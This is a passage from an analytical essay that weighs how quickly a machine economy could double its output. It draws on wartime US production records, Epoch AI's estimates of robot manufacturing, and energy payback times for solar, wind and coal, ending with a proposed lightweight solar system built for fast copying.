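A few tasks that machines can't do might hold back all the rest. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. They explain this by "weak links", slowly improving tasks that limit total output however much the other tasks improve.

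Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies a similar idea to physical work. Seeing, moving and handling objects are easy for people but may take far more computing than reasoning does. In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, and machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If computing power doubled every year, they would take over physical work after 27 years. Bara also considers the case where no amount of computing could automate some physical tasks. Human labour would then limit growth indefinitely.

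Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last tasks. This greatly weakens the objection for the first few doublings. But a 20-fold increase is only 4.3 doublings, or a little over four years at one doubling a year. That may not be long enough to automate the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

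The reply also depends on workers moving quickly to the remaining jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy with limited retraining places. When automation spreads over 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 per cent. The model is about workers' welfare rather than machine growth, but it suggests that a faster build-out would leave fewer displaced workers available to help with it.

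### Slow adoption and regulation

Companies may also take years to adopt a technology that works. Binder answers that this would only postpone the growth, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also argues that banning the factories in one place would move them to another, and that some country would eventually accept them for the profits or the power.

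These replies work well for a single delay at the start and for a ban in one country, but not for slow permits, which would hold up every new factory and power line. Waiting for a permit counts as a construction delay in the growth calculation, and a two-year delay for buildings lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. Ordinary planning rules could therefore slow every doubling without anyone deciding to stop the build-out. A country that wanted to grow quickly could waive these rules, but the growth rate would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

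### Missing demand and diminishing returns

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that someone has to want the products. If machine owners spent all their income on more machines, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse and the new factories would stand idle, like the empty cities Chinese developers have built. It also argues that as machines make goods cheaper, people spend more of their income on services that still need human workers, so these services come to limit economic growth (an effect called cost disease).

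Binder accepts that cost disease is real but measures physical output rather than its monetary value. Steel production could double every year while GDP grew much more slowly, because steel would become cheap. Physical output is the better measure of how many machines or weapons an economy can make.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so consumer demand could support the early growth but not thousandfold growth. Beyond that point, growth would need another source of demand for machines, such as an arms race. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high. This prediction about their behaviour is plausible, but the tables provide no evidence for it. A forum post introducing Forethought's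 interview with Binder makes the similar point that his work shows such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

The foundation's other main objection concerns diminishing returns. Models of explosive growth assume that doubling capital doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, growth eventually slows. The assumption is reasonable for factories as long as their inputs can double too, since a second identical factory with the same supplies should make as much as the first. It fails when some input can't double, such as land or good ore, so the disagreement is largely about when resources run short.

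### Scarce inputs hidden by averages

An industry average can hide a part that is hard to make. Binder's tables list 398 industries, but the figures for buildings and equipment are available only for about 70 broader groups. A specialised industry such as chipmaking is assigned the average for its whole group, even if its own plants need far more equipment.

Averaging industries together can also make growth look slower. For the United States, the 45-industry table gives a free-labour rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed table, because it merges the industries that can grow with little equipment into broader groups. Neither table can show whether the supply of a single part would fail to keep up.

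Readers asked whether advanced chips might be such a part. Binder, replying as djbinder, said that chipmaking accounts for too little of the equipment to hold back growth, and that an economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip plants. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry. His later estimate with adapted methods allows extra time for new chip plants to start up. However, chipmaking's small share of the equipment shows only that expanding it would be affordable. In the earlier workshop example, the lack of a controller chip stopped the doubling, even though the chip made up less than a thousandth of each machine's weight.

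## Historical records of rapid industrial expansion

Binder's growth rates describe a hypothetical economy. Production records show what real industries did when a customer wanted everything they could make. The fullest records come from the Second World War, when the US government bought the weapons and paid for many of the factories. People did the work, so none of these industries was a self-replicating system, but the records show how fast machines, buildings and materials can multiply when money is not the limit.

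### American output from 1940 to 1944

The aircraft figures in the table come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a collection of Army Air Forces statistics. Most of the others come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the War Production Board, which directed American war industry. The merchant shipping figures for 1941 and 1943 come from the trade magazine *American Machinist*, and the 1942 figure is the Board's three-year total minus those two figures.

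| Output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 |
| Fighters alone | 1,689 | 4,421 | 10,780 | 24,005 | 38,895 |
| Tanks and other vehicles ($ billion) | – | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Merchant ships (million tons) | – | about 1 | about 8 | about 19 | 16.5 |
| Synthetic rubber (long tons) | – | 8,383 | 22,434 | 231,722 | 753,111 |
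| Aluminium (million pounds) | – | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
| Steel (million tons) | – | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |

The 1944 vehicle count includes 17,565 tanks. About 2,700 of the merchant ships built during the war were Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a single standard design.

Monthly aircraft output rose from 255 in January 1940 to 9,086 in March 1944, with an average doubling time of just under ten months. Growth slowed over this period. The doubling time was about seven months between 1940 and 1941, nine months the next year, and 14 months the year after that, and then growth nearly stopped. Synthetic rubber output grew 90-fold in three years from almost nothing, doubling every five and a half months.

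Counting aircraft understates the growth in wartime aircraft production because later planes were heavier. In 1944, industry made four times as many planes as in the 18 months to December 1941, with ten times the total airframe weight. Monthly output therefore doubled about every 15 months by number and about every ten months by weight.

Growth was fastest in narrow categories. Output of the B-29 bomber rose from 92 in 1943 to 1,161 in 1944, doubling every 3.3 months, while total aircraft output rose by only 12 per cent. Orders for training planes were falling at the time, which freed workers and metal for bombers. Output of steel, which nearly every weapon needed, grew by 8 per cent in three years.

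Record times for single products are even less informative. In November 1942 a Californian shipyard launched the Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel. Workers assembled the ship from large prefabricated sections, so the record, like the LEGO robot's 135 seconds, covers only assembly.

### Epoch AI's comparison of demand shocks

In its April 2026 study of robot production, Epoch AI compared how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The table gives m, the factor by which output multiplied per year. The doubling time in months is 12 × 0.693/ln m.

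| Case | Yearly factor before | Yearly factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
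| World output of FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

The rubber figure agrees well with the official series. The fighter figure looks slightly high, since the Army Air Forces series grew by a factor of 2.6 in its fastest year and by an average factor of 2.2 per year from 1940 to 1944.

The table's doubling time of 30 months for drones is puzzling, because production of FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, must have doubled much faster. According to Epoch AI, it grew from small workshops to more than two million drones a year. The table's figure may cover a world market that was already large.

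Epoch AI concludes that in the most comparable cases a demand shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes synthetic rubber, where the factor rose more than fourfold, and drones, where it rose by a fifth. An increase in this range adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the growth rate r. An industry that had not been growing would then have a doubling time of 11 to 25 months.

### Growth by taking over existing resources

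War industry could grow so fast partly because it was a small part of a large economy. At 1939 prices, US war output rose from $10 billion in 1941 to $54 billion in 1944, according to the War Production Board. Civilian output fell from $101 billion to $81 billion. Of the $44 billion increase in war output, $20 billion matched the cut in civilian production and $24 billion came from growth in the whole economy. Total output rose by 22 per cent in the three years, and at that pace it would take more than ten years to double.

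An industry that grows by taking resources from the rest of the economy is limited by the size of that economy. War production was 9 per cent of national output in 1941, so it could have doubled at most three and a half times before it took up all output. It stopped growing at about 40 per cent, which fits the statement, quoted in Time's *government swan song*, that the war never absorbed more than two-fifths of output. A small seed of self-replicating machines could grow in the same way, but only until it became a large part of the economy.

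The United States also lacked full closure. It could obtain almost no domestic supply of 48 of the 136 raw materials on the official list of strategic and critical materials, including an ore for vacuum tubes. Imports in 1944 cost less than 5 per cent of war spending, but the Board thought production would have suffered seriously without them.

### Machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes, grinders and milling machines, cut and shape metal. They make parts for almost every other machine, including more machine tools, so their wartime expansion is the closest historical case to replication.

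| Period | Value of US machine tools made |
|---|---|
| 1938 | $145 million |
| 1939 | $200 million |
| 1940 | $450 million |
| 1941 | $775 million to $840 million |
| April 1942 to June 1943 | about $1.2 billion a year |

The 1938 figure comes from *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), which reproduces a 1941 review. Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* gives the 1939 figure and the higher 1941 figure, and Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives the 1940 figure and the lower 1941 figure. The last row comes from *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (2016), in which the economic historians Ristuccia and Tooze compare American and German industry.

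The growth between 1939 and 1940 was equivalent to a doubling in ten months. The doubling time rose to about 14 months a year later, and to more than two years after that. The War Production Board asked for $166 million worth of tools a month in 1942, but from April the builders averaged about $100 million. These are money values, so rising prices account for some of the growth.

The number of tools in use grew far more slowly than the number made each year. Ristuccia and Tooze count 896,000 tools in American metalworking at the start of 1940 and 1,518,000 at the end of 1944. The stock grew 1.7-fold in five years, a doubling time of 6.6 years. The average tool bought in those years cost about $5,500, so $100 million a month paid for roughly 18,000 tools. At that rate, the builders would have needed about four years to make as many tools as the country had in 1940.

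Metalworking output nevertheless grew 4.6-fold between 1939 and 1944. One can split this into three factors:

- The number of machine tools grew 1.7-fold.
- The number of workers per tool grew 1.5-fold.
- Output per worker grew 1.8-fold.

The product of the three is 4.6. New tools account for only about a third of the growth, measured in doublings.

The rise in workers per tool reflects longer hours and an end to idleness. After ten years of depression, American metalworking produced less in 1939 than in 1929, and many machines were little used. In 1941 President Roosevelt urged that machine tools run 24 hours a day, seven days a week, according to a memoir by production chief Donald Nelson, quoted in Rosenblatt. A plant that goes from 40 hours a week to 160 can double its output twice without new machines, but then it has almost no hours left to add.

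Output per worker rose because factories made long runs of the same product and bought better tools. Ristuccia and Tooze estimate that more tools contributed 6 per cent of the growth in output from 1939 to 1944, more workers 40 per cent, and higher productivity 54 per cent. Their calculation seems to contain an error, because it uses the 282 per cent increase in output since 1929 instead of the 360 per cent increase since 1939 in their own index. With the 1939 figure, higher productivity contributed 64 per cent and more tools 5 per cent.

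Germany's stock of machine tools grew by 58 per cent between 1938 and January 1945, almost as much as the American stock, but its metalworking output only doubled between 1939 and 1944. Germany had fewer idle machines at the start than the United States, and it depended heavily on forced labour.

#### Conversion and new plants

Converting a factory raises the output of one product without adding to the total number of machines. The U.S. Department of War's *During WWII, Industries Transitioned From Peacetime to Wartime Production* describes how American factories that had made cars, appliances and toys switched to war work. The machine-tool industry expanded this way too. According to *1941 mechanical engineering*, a General Motors plant built planers, which cut flat metal surfaces, using an established maker's designs and casting patterns. Using existing designs let companies skip the slow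 work of designing a new machine. Printing-press factories built other tools.

New plants took longer. Time reported in early 1942 that most weapons then in use were about six months old and came from plants that had opened in 1941, after ordering their machine tools in late 1940. Tools made in 1942 would produce weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944. Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run in Michigan delivered 24 aircraft in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Lags of this length sharply reduce the growth rate calculated in the industrial accounts.

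#### The scarcest tools

The total number of tools rose only 1.7-fold, but some types had to increase about as fast as output. Of the types listed here, thread grinders, which finish precise screw threads, grew fastest. Their number rose 7.8-fold between 1940 and 1945, doubling about every 20 months. Machines for precision boring rose 6.3-fold and one type of gear-cutting machine 6.7-fold. Ristuccia and Tooze call these "bottleneck" tools and count about a third of a million of them.

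This supports Binder's view that an economy can grow by improving its mix of equipment, without copying everything in proportion. But multiplying the number of tools of every type by 1.7 would have left too few thread grinders.

### Why wartime growth stopped

In American war production during the Second World War, removing one shortage exposed the next. After the fall of France in 1940, the main shortages were of factories and machine tools. Once the tools were in place, factories could use more metal than the country produced. When metal supplies improved, shortages of bearings, valves, small motors and crankshafts delayed production. The War Production Board wrote that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." In the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more products were behind schedule than on schedule.

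By 1944 there was enough metal and factory space, and labour was the scarcest resource. Unemployment had fallen from five million in 1941 to 0.8 million, and the armed forces had grown from 1.6 million to 11.4 million. Employment in manufacturing, mining and construction fell by 1.4 million between 1943 and 1944.

Falling orders also slowed production. The government's target for munitions in 1944 fell from $68.6 billion in January to $62.1 billion in December, partly because aircraft losses were lower than expected and partly because some targets could not be met. Aluminium production fell by a third during the year.

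Demand for machine tools fell much sooner. A factory that has the tools it needs buys few more, even at full output, so tool orders depend on how fast production is growing. In December 1942 the US still had over a billion dollars' worth of unfilled orders, enough for nine months' work, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). But the last big government order for the aviation industry had come that November, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*, and by August 1945 employment in the industry had dropped sharply. The US never tried to keep doubling its stock of machine tools, so the records do not show how long it could have done so.

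### Robot production in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates current robot production as follows.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

Humanoid robot shipments have kept up their pace of growth. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. That is a yearly rate of at least 44,000, which implies a doubling time of about six months since 2025. Chinese companies supplied more than 97 per cent of the world total (TechNode, 2026, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*). Morgan Stanley has raised its forecast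 of China's shipments for the whole year from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

However, Epoch AI found that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do useful work. In September 2026, *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) still identified reliability and cost as the next test. Robotic arms, which have done useful work for decades, double only every eight years. The humanoid trend therefore shows how fast a small industry can grow with parts from larger ones, but it is much weaker evidence about growth to tens of millions of robots a year.

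#### Gear units

The cap of about 500,000 humanoids a year comes from the supply of two components. The world makes about three million planetary reducers (precision gearboxes for joints that bear heavy loads) a year, and Epoch AI's typical humanoid needs six. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers a year, and each robot needs four. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would run out at about 1.25 million robots, and servo motors at about 4.5 million.

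Humanoid production at the 2026 rate is about three and a half doublings below the gearbox cap, and would reach it in less than two years if it keeps doubling every six months. Epoch AI expects reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks strong demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot.

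In August 2026, parts makers were working to make robot components easier to mass-produce. The head of Schaeffler in China told an industry conference that most companies still machined one kind of robot reducer, which made mass production slow, and that Schaeffler had switched to stamping it (张, 2026, *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*). A single robot joint still needed dozens of bolts. An executive at a robot maker said some parts were not on the market, so companies had to develop their own. These problems look solvable, but each solution requires new equipment before it yields more robots.

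#### Factory construction

Epoch AI estimates that a new robot factory in China takes six to nine months to set up at best, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, though converting a car plant can take as little as six to 10 months. The company has to put up the building, install and test the production line, and train people to run it. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in about eight months.

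Epoch AI calculates that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The estimate assumes that Agility's RoboFab, a US factory, reaches 60 per cent of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 a year, so its output per square foot would have to rise at least 12-fold.

Epoch AI thinks production of five to ten million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Starting from 200,000 a year, production would have to double every six to eight months for three years, about as fast as American tank and fighter production grew during World War II. Applying the historical growth factors without checking whether there would be enough parts and factories gives 10 to 30 million a year.

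### What machine labour could change

Epoch AI's estimates assume that people run the factories. Its plants for making ten million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 operators, so each operator would produce at least 83 robots a year, or one every four and a half days. A humanoid that worked as well as an operator could therefore assemble another from finished parts in less than a week. Robots would speed up growth much more, though, by helping to make the parts.

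Machine workers would also have removed the labour shortage of 1944. A factory could copy a trained worker's skills into each new robot and would not lose robots to conscription. But robots could repeat the gains from longer shifts and the use of idle machines only briefly. Today's plants have spare hours, but once they run day and night, output can grow only as fast as the number of machines grows or productivity improves.

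The wartime records may understate how fast industry can grow, mainly because so little of the output was new productive equipment. In 1944 the US made $61 billion worth of munitions and spent $9 billion on expanding its facilities. If a tenth of the munitions work had gone into machine tools instead, at $5,500 each, it would have produced about 1.1 million tools a year, enough to copy the country's whole stock in 16 months. This calculation is rough, since a shell factory cannot easily make lathes, and a growing economy would also need more steelworks, mines and power stations. American steel production had grown by less than 3 per cent a year.

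## Energy payback calculations

More steelworks and mines need more power stations, which take energy to build. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. Payback time limits growth no matter how cheap labour and machines become.

### The growth bound

Suppose that an economy gets all its energy from one kind of solar panel with a payback time of τ days. By definition, a panel that delivers 1 MJ (megajoule) a day takes τ MJ to build. If the panels together deliver P megajoules a day and all of it goes into making more panels, each day adds P/τ to the daily output:

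dP/dt = P/τ

This is the usual growth formula with r = 1/τ. Any other use of energy slows growth, so 1/τ is the maximum rate, and the doubling time is at least 0.693 × τ.

A panel that takes 100 MJ to build and yields 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. Ten such panels deliver 100 MJ on the first day, enough to build an eleventh. The eleven then deliver 110 MJ the next day, and after seven days there are 10 × 1.1^7, or about 19.5, panels. If new panels start work continuously rather than once a day, the number doubles in 6.93 days. This is shorter than the payback time because the new panels also supply energy for building more.

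If only a fifth of the energy goes into new panels, the maximum growth rate falls to a fifth and the doubling time rises to about 35 days.

*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) includes a similar condition in a model of economic growth. A coal mine needs more work for every tonne it produces, whereas a solar panel keeps delivering energy once built. In the model, solar panels are the only energy source that can drive long-run growth in output per person. They can do so, for example, if robots make the panels, robots and energy make the robots, and the panels return enough energy for the energy spent making them. The model does not estimate how fast this growth would be.

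### Payback times of existing power sources

Rooftop solar systems in Europe have an energy payback time of about a year. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022) gives 1.2 years for silicon panels and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride, a thin-film material. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) quotes 0.9 to 1.1 years from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, but its own inventory implies a longer time. In that inventory, a rooftop system in central Europe has an energy return of 18.6 to 20.4 over 30 years, meaning it delivers about 19 times the energy it requires. Dividing 30 years by the return gives a payback time of 1.5 to 1.6 years.

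Much of the energy used to make a silicon panel goes into purifying the silicon. Michael Dale, a Stanford researcher, told Industrial Info that about half is used to turn raw silica into wafers, the thin slices that become solar cells. Turning the wafer into a cell takes much less. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists 17 to 20 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per square metre for this step. A square metre of panel rated at 0.2 kilowatts would generate that much in about five weeks in central Europe.

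Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, take their wind and coal figures from a 2002 study of Japanese power plants, which they call considerably outdated, especially for wind. Both sources return six times the energy spent on them over 30 years, but the payback time is 3.39 years for wind and only 0.15 years, or eight weeks, for coal. Wind takes longer because a wind farm needs most of its energy input before it starts running, while a coal plant needs most of it during operation. The coal figure also excludes the energy in the coal itself.

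Kessides and Wade calculate that coal power can double in 1.3 years and wind power in 28.5 if a fifth of the output goes into new plants. The wind result depends heavily on the share reinvested. A fifth of the output supports growth of 0.059 per year, but replacing turbines after 30 years uses up more than half of that. If all the output were reinvested, wind power could double in about three years, even at the old payback time.

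Binder also used the US industrial accounts to calculate payback times of about 30 days for electricity generation with today's mix of plants and 41 days for oil and gas extraction. These times are short because each includes only inputs of the industry's own product. The electricity figure, for instance, includes the electricity needed to build power plants but not the gas they burn.

| Power source | Payback time | Estimate from |
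|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar in Europe, silicon | 1.2 years | Frischknecht |
| Rooftop solar in Europe, cadmium telluride | 0.9 years | Frischknecht |
| Rooftop solar in central Europe | 1.5 to 1.6 years | Calculated from Beck |
| Wind in Japan, 2002 data | 3.39 years | Kessides and Wade |
| Coal in Japan, 2002 data | 8 weeks | Kessides and Wade |
| US electricity, today's mix | 30 days | Binder |
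| US oil and gas extraction | 41 days | Binder |

For nuclear plants, construction time may matter more than payback time. Binder puts energy payback at around a year across present-day energy sources. Suppose a nuclear plant also has a payback time of one year, but the energy needed to build it is used, on average, two and a half years before it starts up. The maximum growth rate then falls from 1.0 to 0.38 per year, and the doubling time rises from 8 to 22 months.

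### Primary and delivered energy

Most published payback times for solar power count primary energy, which is the energy in the fuel that enters a power station rather than in the electricity that leaves it. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition. Each unit of solar electricity then counts as the fuel energy that an ordinary power station would need to generate it. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) assumes that power stations turn 31.1 per cent of their fuel energy into electricity, so 1 kWh of solar electricity counts as 3.2 kWh of primary energy.

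The energy payback time of a solar power system can differ by a factor of three depending on whether its output is counted as electricity or as the fuel needed to generate that electricity. According to Beck, recent studies put the primary energy needed for a system at 13,600 to 14,800 MJ per kilowatt of rated capacity. In the fairly sunny conditions that Louwen and colleagues use as a standard, a kilowatt of panels generates 4,590 MJ of electricity a year, equivalent to 14,760 MJ of fuel. Assuming the system needs 14,000 MJ per kilowatt, the payback time is 0.95 years if output is counted as fuel and just over three years if it is counted as electricity.

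A factory that runs only on its own panels has an energy payback time between 0.95 and about three years. It would be 0.95 years if making the panels took only electricity, because the conversion would apply equally to the energy spent and the energy delivered. If making them took only heat from burning fuel, electric furnaces would have to replace all that heat, and the payback time would be about three years. Real solar factories and their suppliers use both electricity and fuel. Binder estimates 1.6 years for an electrified US economy running on solar power, which is within this range.

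Energy return figures can also differ in how they treat energy that a plant takes from its own output. *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) argues that this choice determines whether the figure measures the surplus left for society or the efficiency of the production process. Growth depends on the plant's annual surplus relative to the energy needed to build it.

### Power at night and in winter

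Payback times for solar panels usually leave out storage. A solar-powered factory without storage must either stop at night, which wastes machine time, or draw on another power source. Beck estimates how much storage and backup reduce the energy return of a central European system that gets 80 per cent of its power from wind and 20 per cent from solar.

| Storage or backup | Energy return |
|---|---|
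| None | 10.7 to 16.0 |
| Batteries for one hour | 7.1 to 12.5 |
| Batteries for 24 hours | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Hydrogen stored between seasons | 3.4 to 7.7 |
| Backup plants burning pipeline gas | 1.2 to 2.6 |

A system with a return below 1 never produces as much energy as was spent on it, so it could not reproduce itself. But these are illustrative cases for a region with long, dark winters, and Beck did not optimise them. A self-replicating industry could operate in a sunny desert, where it would mainly need to store power for the night, and it could use batteries that take less energy to make.

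### The solar industry's energy balance

The solar industry's history provides a test of the growth bound. The energy the industry uses for growth, divided by the energy its panels deliver, is roughly its growth rate times its energy payback time. If this ratio is more than 1, the industry consumes more energy than it produces.

Louwen and colleagues report that solar capacity grew by an average of 45 per cent a year between 1975 and 2015, or r = 0.37. In 1992 the energy payback time was about five years, which limits growth to 0.20 per year if the industry uses only energy from its own panels. An industry growing at the long-run average rate would have used 1.85 times as much energy as its panels delivered. By the mid-2010s the payback time had fallen to about a year, so the same growth would have used 37 per cent of the energy delivered.

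More detailed calculations show the same change. Dale and Sally Benson found in *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry* (2013) that the industry was still a net consumer of electricity in 2010 but had a better than even chance of being a net producer in 2012. According to *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013), the industry had run an energy deficit since 2000, and in about 2008 it consumed 75 per cent more energy than it produced. Dale and Benson expected it to repay the energy debt from its early growth by 2020 at the latest.

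Louwen and colleagues estimate that by 2011 the solar industry had generated as much energy in total as it had consumed. Dale and Benson put its first annual surplus later, probably in 2012. Both dates can't be right on the same accounting, because the industry can't make up its cumulative deficit before it has a year of surplus. Part of the difference is that Louwen and colleagues count primary energy, which gives solar electricity more credit, while Dale and Benson count electricity. Louwen and colleagues' date also ranges from 1997 to 2018, depending on how well the panels performed and how fast the energy needed to make them fell.

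The industry could exceed the bound because it bought outside energy, mostly from fossil fuels. A small self-replicating system could do the same by drawing on the existing grid, as war industries drew on the civilian economy. It would have to stay within the bound once it needed more energy than the grid could spare.

The bound can also rise as panels take less energy to make. That energy fell by 12 to 13 per cent each time total solar capacity doubled. Louwen and colleagues mention an earlier study that assumed it would stay fixed, and so put the sustainable growth rate of one kind of silicon panel at only about 7 per cent a year.

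### A solar system built for fast copying

In June 2026 Binder published a design for a solar power system that would generate the energy used to build it in days rather than a year. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most panels at any time are new, so Binder designed each part to last one year and made it as light as he could.

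The panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fix with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other infrared. In a sunny place, a square metre would deliver 40 watts on average over day and night.

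Copper cables carry the current to converters, which raise the voltage, and aluminium lines take it to the factories. Iron-air batteries store power for the night. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. The batteries return only about 55 per cent of the electricity put into them, but their efficiency matters less here than the low energy needed to mine the ore.

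For a system with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the energy needed per watt of average output is:

| Part | Energy to make it (MJ per watt) |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.572 |
| Storage | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.90 |

Each watt of output takes 0.90 MJ to build and delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so the payback time is 0.90/0.0864, or 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used in construction goes into the electrical equipment, so moving the factories closer to the panels would save more than making the panels thinner. With no long-distance transmission, the payback time is 4.3 days with storage and 1.7 days without storage.

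These figures assume today's methods of making materials. If making each material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the 10.4 days would fall to 3.4, but no real factory could reach this minimum.

### Energy in factories and delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if factories took no energy to build. The energy used to build a factory is normally small compared with the energy used to make everything it produces over its lifetime, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little so far.

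Building Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ, and smelting a year's output takes about 62 million MJ, so the cell uses as much energy in 16 days as it took to build. In an economy growing at rate r, the average age of equipment is 1/r. If that average age is also 16 days, building the cell adds as much to the energy needed to make the aluminium as smelting does.

Adding up 36 such processes gives a payback time that rises with the growth rate:

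τ = 10.4 + 154 × r

where τ is in days and r is per day. Since r cannot exceed 1/τ, the fastest possible growth satisfies

154 × r² + 10.4 × r = 1

which gives r = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen the doubling time further, as they do for the whole economy. Refining copper takes about a week, and a solar panel installed at sunset produces no power until morning. Most factories would take two to three weeks to build, and those that run hottest would take up to five, partly because their linings crack if heated too quickly. The table shows how each step changes the shortest possible doubling time.

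| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling, energy for the power system only (days) | With factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transmission, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| No transmission, with storage | 4.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

The first design recovers the energy used to build it six times as fast as the last, but it can double less than twice as fast because factories account for most of the limit on its growth. When power is sent over 1,000 kilometres, storage speeds up growth even though batteries take energy to make. Without storage, power lines must be thick enough to carry the midday peak, and the system needs more factories because they work only in daylight.

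The last column assumes that all the factories are close together, so it allows no time for moving materials. Each material typically passes through two or three stages of transport, and a few days at each would add more delay than the processing. Even with 12 days at every stage, Binder finds that the four designs could double in about ten days to a month.

### Untested assumptions

Nobody has built this system. The best laboratory cells of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency, but losses in joining cells into a panel would lower that to between 22 and 25 per cent. The design assumes 25 per cent from mass-produced thin sheets, which would have to survive a year outdoors. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have demonstrated for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year.

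Short-lived panels and less efficient batteries would not necessarily slow growth much. If output doubled every 16 days, only about 7 per cent of all the panels ever built would be more than two months old, so replacing panels that failed at that age would take little extra production. Replacements would take a much larger share of output once growth slowed and the whole stock had to be renewed. Simpler catalysts would lower the batteries' efficiency from about 55 to 50 per cent.

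The energy needed to build the factories matters more. Binder used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate the lightest plant that could carry out each process and how long it would take to build. For most of the plants that contribute most to the total, the nearest equivalents in today's industry take one to six times as much energy to build, relative to the energy passing through them. For trucks the factor is 19, partly because the design has them running day and night. If every plant took twice as much energy to build, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to about 16. Using today's factories and their suppliers would raise it to 32 days, not counting delays.

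That last result makes a doubling time of weeks for the energy system more plausible, because it does not rely on unusually light factories. It still relies on the new panels and batteries, and on robots that can build and run everything without people. The design would also run short of some elements as it grew.

### From the energy system to the whole economy

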